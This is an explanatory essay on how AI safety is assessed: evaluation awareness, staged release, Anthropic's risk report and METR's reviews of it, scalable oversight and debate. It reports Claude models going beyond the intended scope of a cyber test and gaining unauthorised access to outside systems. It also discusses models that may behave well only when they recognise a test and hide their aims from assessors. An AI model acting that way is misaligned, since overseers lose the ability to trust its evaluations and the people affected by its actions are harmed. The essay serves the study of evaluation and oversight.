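Drug developers handle this trade-off by approaching the final test in stages, so that an early failure harms far fewer people than it would after approval. AI companies can do the same by giving a model to a few users first or letting it act only with a person's permission. This is better than releasing it to everyone at once, and it should catch many ordinary faults.

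King contrasts nature, which does not try to deceive the experimenter, with opponents in business, politics and war, who may. A misaligned model could resemble such an opponent. Unlike a drug in a small trial, it might behave well until it had more freedom, if it recognised the test and expected people to restrict or retrain it for misbehaving. Good results from the early stages would then reveal little about how it would behave in the last one.

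### Models that recognise tests

Models can often tell tests from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the experiment shows that models can recognise tests but doesn't show that they tend to act on this ability, though models have become much more capable since then.

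In the earlier example, suppose a dangerous model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in them, and gives itself away half the time in the other 10%. It then has a 95% chance of passing each test. Ten independent passes would lower the assessor's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 13%, whereas they would lower it to 0.02% if the model recognised none of the tests.

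Making a test more realistic is one response, but it can also let the model cause harm outside the test. In a cybersecurity challenge, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and that its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

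Other tests affected real systems by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. It then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

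These cases suggest that a test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere, while another may behave well only because it thinks it is being tested. In either case, the assessor needs to know what the model believed about its situation, and its behaviour alone may not reveal that.

### METR's review of a risk report

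Companies already have to make overall judgements of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. It bases this on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent most serious harm. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unknown form of misalignment that affects their behaviour in most situations. The table shows the four lines of evidence for this last claim.

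| Evidence | How likely the misalignment is, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Experience with the company's earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way the company trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the models' alignment | Unlikely |
| All four together | Very unlikely |

The overall conclusion is stronger than any of the four it rests on, which is reasonable if the four lines of evidence could fail independently. But a model that hides its aims well could have passed the alignment tests, and if earlier models hid theirs too, Anthropic's experience with them would be equally misleading. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude's errors may overlap with those of the models being assessed.

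METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because they judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

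The two organisations therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the difference matters for future models. If good training made a model safe, a more capable successor trained in the same way may be safe too, but an argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities no longer applies once a successor acquires them.

The review cost far less than a clinical trial but was much less thorough. Jurkovic and colleagues, who call it relatively lightweight, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or the underlying data. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR says the company's feedback did not change its conclusions.

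METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the report's section on AI systems that automate AI research, but the extra information did not settle the matter. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's related *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the check as they can with a Lean proof.

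Some critics doubt that METR can do this job. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company writes. But Gyges is right that a reviewer without authority cannot stop a release. METR's staff may also share assumptions with the people they know at AI companies.

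### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people judge work that they could not judge well alone. An AI assistant might criticise a paper, break a question into smaller parts or argue against another AI in front of a human judge. To test whether this help works, researchers need tasks that are hard for the judge but whose answers the experimenter knows.

Leike describes a simple way to create such tasks. The experimenter makes a second version of a real answer, with a subtle flaw added. Each judge sees one of the two versions at random and looks for a flaw, either with or without AI help. In an experiment by Leike's team at OpenAI, people who read AI-written criticisms found more flaws in summaries than people who didn't. This was true of summaries written by AI, summaries written by people, and summaries to which people had deliberately added flaws.

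The effect was modest, and the deliberate flaws may have been unusually easy to find. Members of Leike's audience also pointed out that any edit may leave traces, so a judge might learn to spot altered text without understanding what is wrong with it. An AI assistant could be especially good at this if another AI had introduced the flaw.

Debate has produced a larger effect. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge questions about stories they could not read, while two AI systems that could read the story argued for different answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. However, the debaters could settle many points by quoting the story, but there is no text they could quote to settle whether a new model is dangerous.

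Splitting a safety assessment into smaller questions also leaves some of them hard to answer. One might be how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no good way to combine the answers when they are probabilities that depend on one another. A judge could answer all ten questions in the earlier example correctly and still report a risk of 0.02% instead of 11%.

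### Generalisation from tasks people can check

Another approach is to train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that it also does well on those they cannot. Developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better one. Carlsmith suggests testing whether such training carries over by using problems of increasing difficulty. If people can check physics problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train a model on level one and see how it does on level two. Success at level two would be some evidence that the model can also do well at level three.

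Anthropic's April experiment gives a reason to be cautious about relying on that evidence, because methods that worked on one kind of data did not always work on another. The researchers discovered this because they had answers for the new tasks. On a task without answers, they might have assumed the methods still worked.

Bowkis and colleagues identify a deeper problem with the honesty example. A model that learns to predict the results of a flawed honesty test learns about the test and its flaws, and may learn little about honesty. Developers would need either a good theory of when skills carry over to the real task or a way to measure success on that task. They do not yet have the theory, and if they could measure success directly, the task would not be so hard to supervise.

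Carlsmith also hopes to learn about a model from its internal workings. If researchers could tell that a model was honestly trying to do good research, they would have some reason to trust work they could not fully evaluate. But an honest researcher can still be wrong, as the physicists who believed in the aether were.

### Problems with known answers

Both approaches need practice problems whose answers the experimenter knows and the participants do not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions whose answers only a specialist can judge. In Carlsmith's version, experimenters keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. Experimenters could also use research finished after the model's training ended, giving an agent the notes and code from halfway through a project and having it try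 to complete the work.

The most serious weakness of such retrospective tests here is that somebody has already solved each problem. Success would show that people can supervise AI on questions human experts can answer, but they might not be able to assess a far more capable system. Carlsmith would accept this limitation at first, since the plan is to match the best human researchers before going further.

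Practice problems could still test the step that causes most concern. Bowkis and colleagues propose asking agents to forecast related events and checking whether the forecasts account for the connections between those events. They also suggest asking an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies, few enough for people to check. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and researchers could score its predictions to measure how much the new studies had preserved. A good score would not show that the original conclusions were right.

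Their most direct proposal is a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of alignment papers and another team, with its own AI help, tries to find them. Because the organisers would know where the errors were, they could calculate the share that the second team missed and compare methods of review. Researchers could run this contest safely with current models. The result would cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, but it would replace some of the argument about AI mistakes with a measurement.
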